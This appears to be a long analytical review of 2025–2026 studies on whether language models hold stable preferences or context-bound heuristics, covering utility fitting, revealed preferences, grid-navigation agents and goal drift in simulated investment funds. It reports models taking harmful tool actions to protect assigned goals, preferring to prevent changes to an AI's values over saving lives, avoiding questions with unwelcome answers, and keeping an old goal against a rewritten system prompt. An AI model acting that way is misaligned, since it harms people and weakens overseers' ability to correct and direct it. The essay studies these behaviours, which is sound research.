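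Each model answered 300 questions, sorted into nine groups, 15 times each. For five models, no utility function fitted the average answers in any group. For the sixth, Qwen 3.6, the test rejected a common utility function in four groups. The best-fitting utility functions missed by 1.6–6.1% of the typical price for flights and apartments and by 18.9–44.9% for hotels. In 2.1–12.5% of comparisons, depending on the model, the two kinds of question clearly favoured different offers.

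These are estimates of what somebody else wants, so they aren't direct evidence against a unified objective. A model could have one goal, such as being helpful, and still estimate a stranger's budget inconsistently. People also state different values when a question changes. The result is relevant because it involves two question formats, and Ford and colleagues point out that a ranking without cycles doesn't guarantee consistent dollar amounts. A utility function that reproduces one set of answers may therefore not fit another set about the same items.

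### Why the verdicts differ

In a forced choice, the model only has to compare two outcomes. The points game gives the model an explicit goal and measures whether a penalty can override it. A model with a perfectly stable ranking of outcomes could do well on the first test but show no trade-off on the second, because the goal it was given outweighs everything in the ranking.

Averaging over both orders also removes some inconsistency before anyone measures it. Suppose a model chooses an outcome ten times out of ten when it comes first, but four times out of ten when it comes second. The average is a 70% preference, whereas a tester who used only one order would have recorded 100% or 40%. Averaging is reasonable for finding the ranking underneath a bias towards one position, but misleading for predicting the model's answer to a single question, where the options come in a particular order.

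Much of the remaining disagreement comes from how the tests define success. GPT-4o's 92.0% is a score on single pairs, while a ladder curve passes only if it doesn't fall at any of six steps. If each step had an independent 8% chance of falling, only 0.92⁶, or about 61%, of curves would pass, close to the average that Ajayi and colleagues found. The two kinds of error aren't the same, so the match is only suggestive, but similarly consistent models could score 92% on one test and 60% on the other.

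The tests also differ in how hard their comparisons are. Random triples usually contain outcomes of very different value, such as a kayak and a global catastrophe, so a little noise can't reverse the preference. Neighbouring steps of a ladder are closer in value, so reversals are more likely. Cycles are rare in random triples and common on ladders, but a single noisy ranking could produce both results.

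### A shallow cue passes the same test

Suppose a model has no goals about any of these outcomes. It compares two descriptions by the tone of their words and chooses the one that sounds better. The scores below are made up, but the outcomes are close to ones on the *Utility Engineering* list.

| Outcome | How good it sounds |
|---|---|
| Scientists discover a new species in the Amazon | 3 |
| A famous athlete sets a world record | 2 |
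| You receive a kayak | 1 |
| Global poverty rates decline by 10% | −1 |
| A budget dispute shuts down the US government | −2 |
| An asteroid devastates the Earth | −4 |

These choices can't contain a cycle, because they follow the order of the scores. A tester who asks only about the five pairs of neighbours in the table learns the whole ranking and can predict the other ten pairs perfectly. If each score also fluctuates with a variance of 1, the model's choices match the Thurstonian formula exactly. The model would choose the kayak over the fall in poverty 92% of the time only because "poverty" and "decline" sound bad, and the tester might wrongly conclude that it values a kayak more than relief for millions of people.

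A model that responded only to tone wouldn't value a lottery at close to the average of its prizes. Tone also can't explain the portfolio choices, where the options differ only in their numbers. But a simple rule such as "higher return is good and higher risk is bad" would produce most of the portfolio results, and the model might use that rule only when comparing investments.

Other findings that seem to favour a real value system could also come from a model that judges outcomes by how good or bad their wording sounds. Mazeika and colleagues trained probes that could predict an outcome's utility from a large model's activations, but a model that judged tone would also need to represent tone. More capable models had more similar utilities, which the researchers attribute to overlapping training data, but that overlap would also teach models similar associations between words and good or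 bad events. Models also valued some situations, such as working hard before a promotion, roughly as if they were steps towards a good result. Tone could explain this too, because working hard sounds better than not working.

Random answering is therefore too weak a baseline, as it was for the maze agents, and a simple score for tone would be better. Rewording the outcomes would also help. If "more people escape poverty" and "poverty declines" describe the same change, a model that cares about poverty should give the same answer to both, while a model that follows tone should answer them differently.

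A model with a unified objective should choose coherently within one question format, but so should a model that relies on a cue specific to that format. Suppose 95% of models with a unified objective would pass a coherence test in one format, and 90% of models that rely on cues would too. Someone who started at even odds should be only about 51% confident that a model has a unified objective after seeing it pass. The two hypotheses differ on whether the model's ranking would still hold when it has to do something other than compare two sentences.

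## Do a language model's preferences carry over to other settings and tasks?

Researchers can test whether a model values the outcomes it ranks or relies on a cue specific to the question format by putting the same outcomes at stake in a different task. If a model's objective gives weight to saving lives, the model should act on that weight whenever its behaviour affects how many people live. If it relies on a cue for comparing two descriptions, that cue doesn't apply when it is writing an essay.

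Testing for transfer therefore distinguishes a unified objective from reliance on cues better than testing for consistency within one format. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 60% of models with a unified objective covering these outcomes would work harder for the ones they rank highly, and that the test would give a false positive for 5% of models that rely on cues. Starting from even odds, a positive result would raise the probability of a unified objective to 92%, and a negative one would lower it to 30%. With the earlier made-up figures, a positive result on a consistency test would raise it only to 51%. The 60% figure isn't higher because a model with a unified objective could also fail the transfer test, for instance if it didn't believe that its work affected the outcome.

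### Offering a model the outcomes it prefers

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) ran this kind of test on seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6 Plus. They first had each model choose between pairs of outcomes in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and political policies. In the first three domains, each outcome saved a number of lives, such as 60 giant pandas or 1,000 people of one religion. The policies ranged from a larger child tax credit to a nationwide ban on abortion.

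They then fitted utilities for each model and domain with the Thurstonian method that Mazeika and colleagues used. These utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% in each of the 28 fits.

Next, each model wrote persuasive essays, abstracts for grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. Zhou and Ackerman compared texts from pairs of prompts that differed only in this outcome, with one outcome from the top third of the model's own ranking and the other from the bottom third. Three other language models judged which text was better without seeing the outcomes, and the majority decided. There were 75 comparisons for each combination of 7 models, 4 tasks and 4 domains, or 8,400 in total.

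To check that the models could write better and that the judges would notice, Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt.

| Prompt tested | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for maximum effort | No appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "You are a world-class essayist" (or translator, etc.) | "You are a skilled essayist" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
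| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, while the appeal for effort did in 25. The win rates cover only the 3,865 of 8,400 pairs that had a winner, but the interval still makes an average advantage of more than about four percentage points unlikely. A preferred outcome made postmortems only about 2 words longer on average, compared with 66 for the appeal for effort.

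### What the missing effect rules out

A reader of Ackerman's blog post *do llms have desires* suggested that the models could probably tell that the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful causes, such as developing bioweapons that target particular ethnic groups, appeared in the same kind of prompt and did change the writing. He added that when models reasoned before writing, they showed belief in the scenario much more often than suspicion.

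The reasoning is better evidence than the results for harmful outcomes. Developers train models to avoid helping with harmful requests, and a mention of bioweapons could trigger that reaction whether or not the model predicts that anyone will fund them. The drop in quality shows that the stated outcome affected the essays, but not that the models predicted their essays would cause it.

Another reader asked whether training had already pushed the models to write as well as they could. Ackerman answered that the appeal for effort easily beat the baseline prompt, so the models still had room to improve. The preferred outcomes didn't beat that baseline, with a win rate of 48.6%.

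However, "room to improve" may mean room to write in a style the judges like. The appeal for effort led to longer texts with rarer words. A model with a preference for winning would have had no reason to change its usual essay if it already rated that essay as its best entry. Ackerman also tried a strongly worded call for effort on standard tests of science, mathematics and programming, where answers are right or wrong, and saw no improvement.

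Another difficulty is that the low-ranked outcomes were also good in three of the four domains. A model that valued human life might write its best essay to save one person as readily as to save 60. Zhou and Ackerman addressed this by comparing preferred outcomes with a competition that offered nothing, and even the prospect of saving 1,000 people produced no better writing than that competition did.

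Policies were the exception, since the models seemed to oppose some of the low-ranked ones. In the tenth of pairs with the largest gap in utility, the preferred side won 57.3% of the time. Ackerman attributes this to the policy pairs, where the models seem to have written worse for policies they ranked low. Dislikes may therefore carry over better than likes, although this figure comes from one of ten groups of pairs and he offered the explanation after seeing the results.

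The points game that Mikaelson and colleagues designed set the model's instructions against its preferences, but in the writing tasks a better essay served both the user and the preferred outcome. Even a small weight on the outcome should therefore have improved the writing, if the model believed the offer and knew how to write a better essay. Most likely, these models don't consider the consequences of their writing when deciding how well to write.

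This is strong evidence against treating the fitted utilities as a general objective. The models could still have a different unified objective, such as producing the kind of answer the user seems to want.

### Advice that follows preferences, and work that mostly doesn't

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute compared several kinds of behaviour with the same preferences. They tested five models, labelled A to E, from two developers on 72 entities that could receive donations. Each model chose between pairs of entities and also ranked 36 of them directly. The ranking from the paired choices closely matched the direct one, with a rank correlation of 0.91 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

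When a user asked which of two entities to donate to, all five models tended to recommend the one they preferred (correlations of 0.94 to 0.98). They also refused more often to give advice about entities they liked less (0.57 to 0.83). Models C, D and E called the donation a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals about their favourite entities, but in only 51–61% of refusals about their least favourite.

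The donation question and the original preference question both ask the model to pick one of two named entities, so the matching answers are weak evidence of a general objective. The advice prompt also acknowledged that the decision was subjective, which may have encouraged the models to answer with their own favourites. The refusals are stronger evidence because refusing is a different kind of behaviour, but they occurred on the same question.

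Slama and colleagues then used a task even less like the original format. The models answered yes-or-no questions about short passages and were told in each prompt that correct answers would win money for a particular entity. Models B and C were more accurate when the money went to entities they preferred, while A and E showed no relationship. Model D tended to be less accurate for its preferred entities, but the effect was significant in only one of two sets of questions. The effects were tiny. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

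Models C and D are the most informative about whether a model has one set of values. Model C favoured its preferred entities in its advice, accuracy and refusals on both tasks, as such a model should. Model D refused less often to give donation advice about its preferred entities, but refused reading questions more often when those entities stood to gain (a correlation of −0.54). A fixed positive weight on those entities can't explain both patterns. Model D's refusals are hard to measure, though, because it failed to give a valid answer to over a third of the donation questions, even after 100 attempts.

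The researchers also gave the models longer tasks that required tools, including cybersecurity challenges, and found no effect of preferences. They tested only ten entities per model and acknowledge that they could have missed a small effect.

Slama and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak effects on task performance. Training for helpfulness may outweigh a real preference, which could then reappear where that training has less influence. This would fit a fixed trade-off dominated by helpfulness. Alternatively, the preferences may be associations learned from text that produce a consistent ranking but have little influence on other behaviour, which would fit a context-bound heuristic. Slama and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a model with different amounts of helpfulness training. If preferences affected the work of the less-trained copies and this effect faded as training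 continued, the first explanation would be more likely.

### The same choice in a news article and a vlog

A preference might also change when the task around the question changes. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models in five contexts. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, or with no task specified, and could reason for up to 768 tokens (a few hundred words) before answering.

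In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as which has the more interesting culture or the higher life expectancy. Pairs of contexts produced significantly different choices in 37% of 300 tests. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figure was also 37%, compared with 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the randomness of the model's answers. Compared with their own averages, all five models ranked countries of the Global South higher in video scripts and countries of the Global North higher when the prompt gave no task.

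The second experiment fitted utilities to 50 outcomes separately in each context. The rankings were similar overall, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts, and the average outcome moved by about 2.5 places.

The overall correlation of 0.96 overstates the support for one objective, because the outcomes included nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease. Almost any way of judging outcomes, even by the tone of their descriptions, would put these at opposite ends in every context. Among outcomes about human lives, the average correlation between contexts was 0.88, and the lowest for any two contexts was 0.71.

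Trhlik and colleagues also computed exchange rates, or how much of one outcome a model would give up for another. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death in a given world region, for six of the seven regions. It did not do this for any region when writing a news article.

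Some of the 2.47 is probably noise. The exchange rate is one utility divided by another, with "no change" fixed at 0. If an outcome's utility is 0.2 in one context and 0.3 in another, every rate with that outcome in the denominator changes by a factor of 1.5. Even if the true rate were the same in all five contexts, the highest noisy estimate would exceed the lowest. Running one context five times and computing the same ratio of highest to lowest would show how much of the 2.47 comes from noise.

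In another experiment, nine models wrote freely on 100 topics in each context, and the researchers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The models' ranking on each trait changed with the context. Agreement between the rankings (Kendall's W) averaged 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no agreement. This result is weak evidence about preferences because the models differed from the baseline by only about 0.3 percentage points, and rankings based on such small differences change easily.

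A model with a single objective could also produce these context effects, so they aren't clear evidence of context-bound heuristics. If the model's one aim is to write what the user needs, it should choose different answers for a vlogger and a journalist, because a video script has to sound like the person presenting it. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments can't separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user expects. A follow-up test could have the model write the script and then divide a budget between the same outcomes according to its own preferences. If the context still affected the division, the model's guesses about what the user expects would be a less likely explanation.

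### Choosing a task and then doing it

Most of these experiments don't require the model to act on its choice. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of tasks and required each model to name its choice and then start on that task. They distinguish *revealed preferences*, which a model shows through what it chooses to do, from *stated preferences*, which it only reports.

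In one experiment, language models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task. They chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. The difference was larger in more capable models.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues offered the models questions in the style of the website Quora. They let the models write whatever they liked, then used a language model to turn the results into questions that would elicit similar texts. Nearly every model preferred these questions to real users' questions of any type. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome. The fitted penalty was 310 Elo points, so if two questions differed only in this respect, a model would pick the one with the unwelcome answer about 14% of the time.

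In a third experiment, the models picked between tasks from real occupations. They tended to prefer professional and technical work to real estate. The models agreed with each other less on these tasks, with typical rank correlations of 0.5 to 0.6, compared with 0.79 on the questions.

Having to do the task makes the choice more realistic, but the model still chooses by comparing two descriptions. It names its option before it starts the work, so responding only to cues in the descriptions would produce the same choices. Each experiment also has its own ranking. To test for a unified objective, researchers could use only the choices between questions to score features that all three kinds of task share, such as tedium or the risk of an unwelcome answer. If those scores predicted which jobs a model picked, the same values would be guiding its choices across quite different tasks.

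A tester could also check whether the model avoids unwelcome truths when it has no choice of task. The tester would give it a single question with an unwelcome answer and check whether its response was vaguer or less complete than its responses to comparable questions. Zhou and Ackerman's results are a reason not to assume that a model's preferences between tasks affect how well it does them.

### How the question changes the gap

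Stated and revealed preferences often disagree, but the size of the gap depends on which answers the researchers allow. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) measured this gap for 24 models and 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. To measure stated preferences, the researchers asked the models which of two values mattered more. To measure revealed preferences, they had the models choose between two actions in 3,000 dilemmas, where each action served some values at the expense of others. They then compared the value rankings from the two methods.

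When the models had to pick a side in both the abstract questions and the dilemmas, the correlation varied widely between models. When they could answer "equal preference" or "depends" to the abstract questions, it rose for most models, including the largest Llama 3.1 model, where it went from about 0.2 to about 0.7. But when they could give these answers in the dilemmas too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

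Removing neutral answers to the abstract questions leaves only the comparisons on which a model has a definite view, and those views better match its choices in the dilemmas. The fall in correlation in the last setup is less informative because many models answered "depends" to most dilemmas, which left too few decisions for a reliable ranking. A correlation near zero therefore doesn't show that these models act against their stated values.

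A model with a single objective could also sensibly answer "depends". The hypothetical mouse with fixed values for the cheese, the corner and each step couldn't say which destination it preferred without knowing the distances. Similarly, if a model had a fixed trade-off between truthfulness and privacy, its choice would depend on how serious the lie was and how sensitive the information was. A consistent ranking of abstract values is therefore a poor test of a unified objective. It is better to test whether the same weights on those values predict the model's choices when the amounts vary.

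Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's own stated ranking into its instructions before the dilemmas. This didn't reliably make the models' choices match their rankings, and it moved the Claude models' choices further from theirs.

### Separating what a model wants from what it believes

A gap between statements and actions might come from a model's beliefs instead of its goals, as with the medical AI that chose between two treatments. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, handle this by asking a model for its probabilities and its decision, then working out which costs would make that decision the best one. As a made-up example, suppose a model thinks a patient has a 30% chance of an infection and recommends treatment. Treating is the better choice only if

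0.3 × cost of missing an infection > 0.7 × cost of treating a healthy patient

so the model is acting as if a missed infection were more than 2.3 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. If it recommended no treatment at 40% for a similar patient, no fixed pair of costs would fit both decisions. According to Wang and colleagues, Yamin's team found only moderate coherence in the models they tested.

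Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, take a similar approach to games in which a player's own interest conflicts with the group's, including one where players share a resource that they can use up. They fit weights on a player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment, and parameters for mistakes such as planning only one step ahead. Preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tests did not consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to one game helped predict play in the others.

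The transfer between games is some of the better evidence for a shared set of values across settings, which a questionnaire could easily miss. But the researchers created players with different priorities by writing 24 versions of the models' instructions. The transfer may therefore come from an instruction that was present in both games, which is a much weaker finding than a goal the model learned in training.

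### From a one-word answer to an action

The way to measure a model's preference with the least compute is to look at the probabilities it gives to "A" and "B" as its next token. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, Jaipersaud and Creager (2026) tested how well these probabilities predict longer behaviour in one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. In each of their 252 conflicts, the model must either take a harmful action or give up a goal from its instructions.

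The researchers first had the model answer with one token and then act by calling a software tool. It took the harmful action about 98% of the time after the token for the harmful option, and about 3% of the time after the token for refusal. The model acted on the token even when the researchers had inserted it themselves, so it may have been staying consistent with the answer it could see in its transcript. The result shows that an answer can determine the action that follows it, but not that one preference produced both.

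Placing 94 of the conflicts inside short fictional stories made the model much more likely to refuse, by a roughly constant amount on the log-odds scale. The order of the conflicts was partly preserved, with a rank correlation of 0.69 between the two versions. The next tests kept the conflicts but changed how the model had to respond and how much it had to work out for itself.

| How the model met the conflict | Harmful choice or action |
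|---|---|
| Story, one-token answer | 37.5% |
| Story, answer in a sentence | 47.8% |
| Story, tool call | 73.8% |
| Simulated mailbox, harmful option explained | 45.3% |
| Simulated mailbox, option left for the model to infer | 25.4% |
| Simulated mailbox, facts left for the model to find | 2.8% |

The first three rows are hard to reconcile with a unified objective over outcomes. The story, the goal and the harm were the same, yet the share of harmful choices almost doubled when the model answered with a tool call instead of a single token. This may be because the model chose the tool call from a list of five, and seeing the harmful action on that list made it look normal. The partly preserved order suggests that the model ranks conflicts similarly across formats, but that its threshold for accepting a harm depends on the format.

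The mailbox results are harder to interpret. In the last version, 84% of runs ended with neither the harmful action nor a refusal, so the 2.8% harm rate is low mostly because the model rarely reached the decision. Among the runs that did reach it, about one in six ended in harm. Those runs may not be typical, since a model that finds all the facts might also handle the conflict differently.

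## What do language model agents reveal when they pursue a goal they were given?

Researchers who study language models as agents usually state the goal in the prompt. If a model moves to a square on a grid because its instructions say to, it has shown that it can adopt a goal, but not that it learned one in training. Its one learned objective might even be to follow instructions, with each assigned goal only a means to that. Success at an assigned goal is therefore weak evidence about whether a model has one learned objective or many context-bound heuristics.

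An agent's departures from its assigned goal are more informative than its pursuit of that goal. A model with one objective that also gives some weight to other things should depart from its instructions in the same direction in every setting, and more often when more of those things are at stake. A model with context-bound heuristics should depart when particular cues are present, perhaps in opposite directions in different settings. Some departures will be mistakes with no consistent direction.

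### A key that opens nothing

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model sees a whole grid as text and must reach a goal square in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. About 97% of its moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids and 79% on 15-by-15 grids. Without walls it never made a mistake, but in full mazes only 67% of its moves were optimal.

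The researchers then rotated the grids, reflected them, transposed them, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes makes the task harder, and none significantly changed the model's performance across 300 pairs of grids. This is some evidence against a directional habit like that of the mouse that runs to the top-right corner. But if the original grids had goals in every direction, a habit of going up would help on some grids and hurt on others, both before and after a rotation, so the model's average performance would stay the same. Checking whether the model's wrong moves tend to go in one direction would be a more sensitive test.

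The researchers added keys to other grids. Some of these grids had a locked door in front of the goal, so the model needed the key. Others had a key but no door, or two equally short paths with a useless key on one of them.

| Grid | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key needed for a door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Useless key, no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17.0% |
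| Two equal paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

In the grids with a key but no door, 75% of the model's mistaken moves went toward the key. The researchers suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competes with the goal in the prompt. Such an association would be a context-bound heuristic triggered by the presence of a key.

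The prompt could be a simpler explanation. Its instructions for these grids describe how keys and doors work and stress that the agent must pick up the key before opening the door. A model that followed them carelessly would fetch a key even when there was no door. To separate the two explanations, a tester could keep the instructions but give the key a made-up name, or keep the key and remove the instructions about doors.

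The percentages would also be easier to interpret with baselines. In open space, about half of all random mistakes would bring the agent closer to the key, and a model that makes 97.2% of its moves correctly makes few mistakes. The paper does not report how often the model took the same path when there was no key on that path, so the 67.3% can only be compared with an assumed 50%.

These results would also fit a model that places a small fixed value on keys, since the model picked up the key more often when doing so required no detour than when it probably required one. Placing the key one, two, three or more steps off the shortest path would help test this. If the model has a fixed trade-off between keys and extra steps, it should make a detour of a given length about equally often in every kind of grid.

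### The map that probes recover

The same researchers trained probes on the model's activations at the end of the prompt and again after its reasoning, just before it gives its move. Each probe receives the activations and the coordinates of a square, and predicts whether the square holds the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11-by-11 grids, a small neural network with one hidden layer classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe, which uses only weighted sums of its inputs. The model therefore doesn't store the map in a form that a linear probe can read accurately. A more powerful probe can also do some of the computation itself, so its higher accuracy is weaker evidence of what the model has worked out.

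The recovered map is blurred. The probe tends to label several neighbouring squares as the goal, though its top prediction is on average less than two squares from the true position, even on the largest grids. The probe also often misses walls.

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves all at once so that its later predictions couldn't build on its earlier ones. A probe that extends its own path could produce a plan that isn't in the activations.

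| Information recovered | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| What each square holds | 75% correct | 60% correct |
| Next move | 41.5% correct | 66.5% correct |
| Next five moves, all correct | 7.3% | lower |
| Distance to the goal | off by 3.16 steps | off by 2.67 steps |

The researchers conclude that reasoning moves the model's representations away from the broad layout and toward the next action. The evidence is good for the next action but thin for a longer plan. The probe got all five moves right 7.3% of the time, far above the 0.1% expected from random guessing, but paths often run straight, so a probe that decoded only the first move could do well by repeating it. For example, if each move matched the previous one 65% of the time, a probe that got the first move right 41.5% of the time and repeated it would get all five right about 7.4% of the time.

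They also tested whether the model's mistakes made sense given its blurred map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were the best moves on the map that the probe recovered. This suggests that many failures come from misperceiving the grid rather than from a lack of goal-directedness.

However, when a move was wrong on the map the probe recovered, it was right on the real grid 87% of the time for the smallest grids and 61% for the largest, so the model must often act on better information than the probe can read. The fit improved when the researchers allowed up to ten candidate positions for the agent and the goal, but adding candidates can only increase the number of moves that count as right.

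### Information that is present and information that is used

A model may never use the information a probe can read from its activations, so the researchers also intervened on the activations. They made pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, chosen so that no move was optimal in both. They then ran the model on one grid while replacing some of its activations with those from the other.

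Replacing activations in a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, even at the positions where the probes had recovered the map. The move did change when the researchers replaced activations in all layers, either over the text of the grid or just before the model output its move. When both grids had the same best move, the model's move stayed the same in all 144 attempts, so the replacement itself wasn't breaking the model.

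Replacing every layer over the grid's text unsurprisingly worked, since it is close to showing the model the other grid. Replacing single layers probably failed because the model keeps the information in several places and can read the grid again while it reasons. The recovered map may be a by-product of processing the prompt. The evidence was stronger for the maze network, where editing one cheese channel sent the mouse to a new place.

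A more useful intervention would edit the model's internal map at several layers, moving the goal to a square the tester chose, and check whether the model walks there. If it did, the tester could repeat the edit in grids with a useless key. A model with fixed values should weigh the key against the relocated goal just as it weighs the key against a real goal at the same distance.

### Ability and effort

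Failing to reach an assigned goal can also mean that a model lacks the ability. The grid researchers gave up on grids with hidden squares for this reason, because GPT-OSS-20B walked into walls and even GPT-5.1 kept retracing its steps. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, address the problem by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all of its abilities:

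GD = (R_model − R_random) / (R_able − R_random)

A model's goal-directedness on a task is (R_model − R_random) / (R_able − R_random), where R_model is its average score, R_random is the score from random choices, and R_able is the score it would get if it fully used its abilities. If random choices build a tower 14 cm high, the model builds one of 16 cm, and its abilities would allow 18 cm, its goal-directedness is (16 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.5. A weak model that fully uses its abilities scores 1.

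Estimating R_able is the hard part. Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and test the model on each part alone. In one task, the model has to build the tallest possible two-block tower, and each measurement of a block's height is off by about 10%. It can measure as often as it likes. They first ask the model only to estimate a block's height, and they record its errors. They then simulate 10,000 choices of blocks with errors of that size to estimate how tall a tower the model could have built.

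Researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on tasks with 3 to 5 blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model measured each block significantly fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro's output included a note that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each only once and built a worse tower than it could have.

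The larger task's longer text doesn't fully explain this. The Gemini models generally did better when the researchers led them through the parts one by one in a single conversation than when the models had to organize the same work themselves. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only a little.

The gap in measuring looks like a context-bound habit, where the model measures carefully when asked for a height but not when asked for a tower. But an agent that incurs a fixed penalty for each step might also measure less when building a tower, because it needs only enough precision to pick the two tallest blocks. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may train models to keep their outputs short, which would create such a penalty. If the blocks were nearly equal in height, a model that weighs accuracy against effort should measure more, while a model following a habit tied to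 the task's wording should take the same number of measurements.

The models also ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, and mostly kept that order when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and doesn't depend much on the task. The support for a stable disposition is modest, since all the tasks involve stacking blocks. The researchers also measured only effort toward the goal in the prompt, and a stable level of effort doesn't show which goals a model has.

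### Drifting in both directions

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, test whether agents keep to an assigned goal under pressure. Their agents manage a simulated investment fund. The *system prompt*, the standing instructions that come before everything else, sets the goal, either to maximize profit or to minimize the emissions of the companies they invest in. News articles and emails from stakeholders then argue for the other goal without ordering the agents to change. The *goal drift* score is the share of the budget that agents put into stocks that suit the assigned goal without pressure, minus the share they put into those stocks under pressure. If pressure lowers the share from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

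The experiment tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system prompt simply stated the goal, agents assigned to profit drifted toward low emissions, with drift scores from 0.51 to 0.93, and agents assigned to low emissions drifted toward profit, with scores from 0.25 to 0.37. Adding that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" removed nearly all the drift.

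A trained preference for the environment could explain why the agents drifted more in one direction, but not why they drifted in both. The simplest explanation for that is that they respond to whoever is writing to them. Arike and colleagues couldn't tell whether the difference in the amount of drift came from the models' own preferences or from more persuasive messages on one side. They noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train for. An agent could have one objective built from these qualities and be misled about how to serve it.

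They also tested whether an agent would return to its goal after a detour. The agent's goal was to minimize emissions, but it first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to buying low-emission stocks in all 240 runs, even after 64 steps of profit-seeking. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps.

Agents failed more often by keeping stocks they should have sold than by buying the wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only low-emission stocks but increasingly held on to polluting ones, despite instructions to sell them. An agent that had adopted profit as its goal would have kept buying for profit, while an agent fully committed to low emissions would have sold the polluting stocks. Haiku's behaviour looks like inertia that affects selling but not buying.

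To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with an equally long block of repeated text. Drift mostly fell, so length wasn't the main cause. They then replaced the agent's messages from the profit-seeking phase with random strings, and drift rose with the number of strings. They interpret this as pattern-matching, in which an agent continues the behaviour it sees in its transcript. But an agent that copies random strings can't trade at all, and the score counts this as drift. Most of the correlations behind the interpretation were also not statistically significant, and the researchers call the interpretation only suggestive.

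### Taking over from a drifting agent

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Under the same kind of pressure, GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift from the profit goal over 30 steps. The researchers then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted toward low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning continued the drift and tended to increase it. Models that reason before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini did so consistently.

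In another test, each model pursued profit for 15 steps. The researchers then rewrote the system prompt so that the goal was to minimize emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, and so did Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit.

Qwen3-235B therefore moved toward low emissions in one test and kept pursuing profit in the other, against its system prompt both times. No fixed preference between profit and emissions fits both results. A rule of continuing whatever the transcript shows does, and it also fits the model's steadiness under ordinary pressure, when its own transcript showed only profit-seeking. Because one short rule predicts all three results, this is some of the clearest evidence in these studies for a heuristic over a preference about outcomes. The rule doesn't fit every model, since Gemini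 2.5 Flash inherited drift from GPT-4o mini but switched goals when the system prompt changed.

Menon and colleagues also checked whether models that resist drift give priority to the system prompt, by putting one goal there and the opposite goal in a user message. The two GPT models followed the system prompt every time, but the Gemini models, which had resisted pressure well, mostly followed the user. A model's resistance to drift was therefore a poor predictor of whose instructions it would follow.

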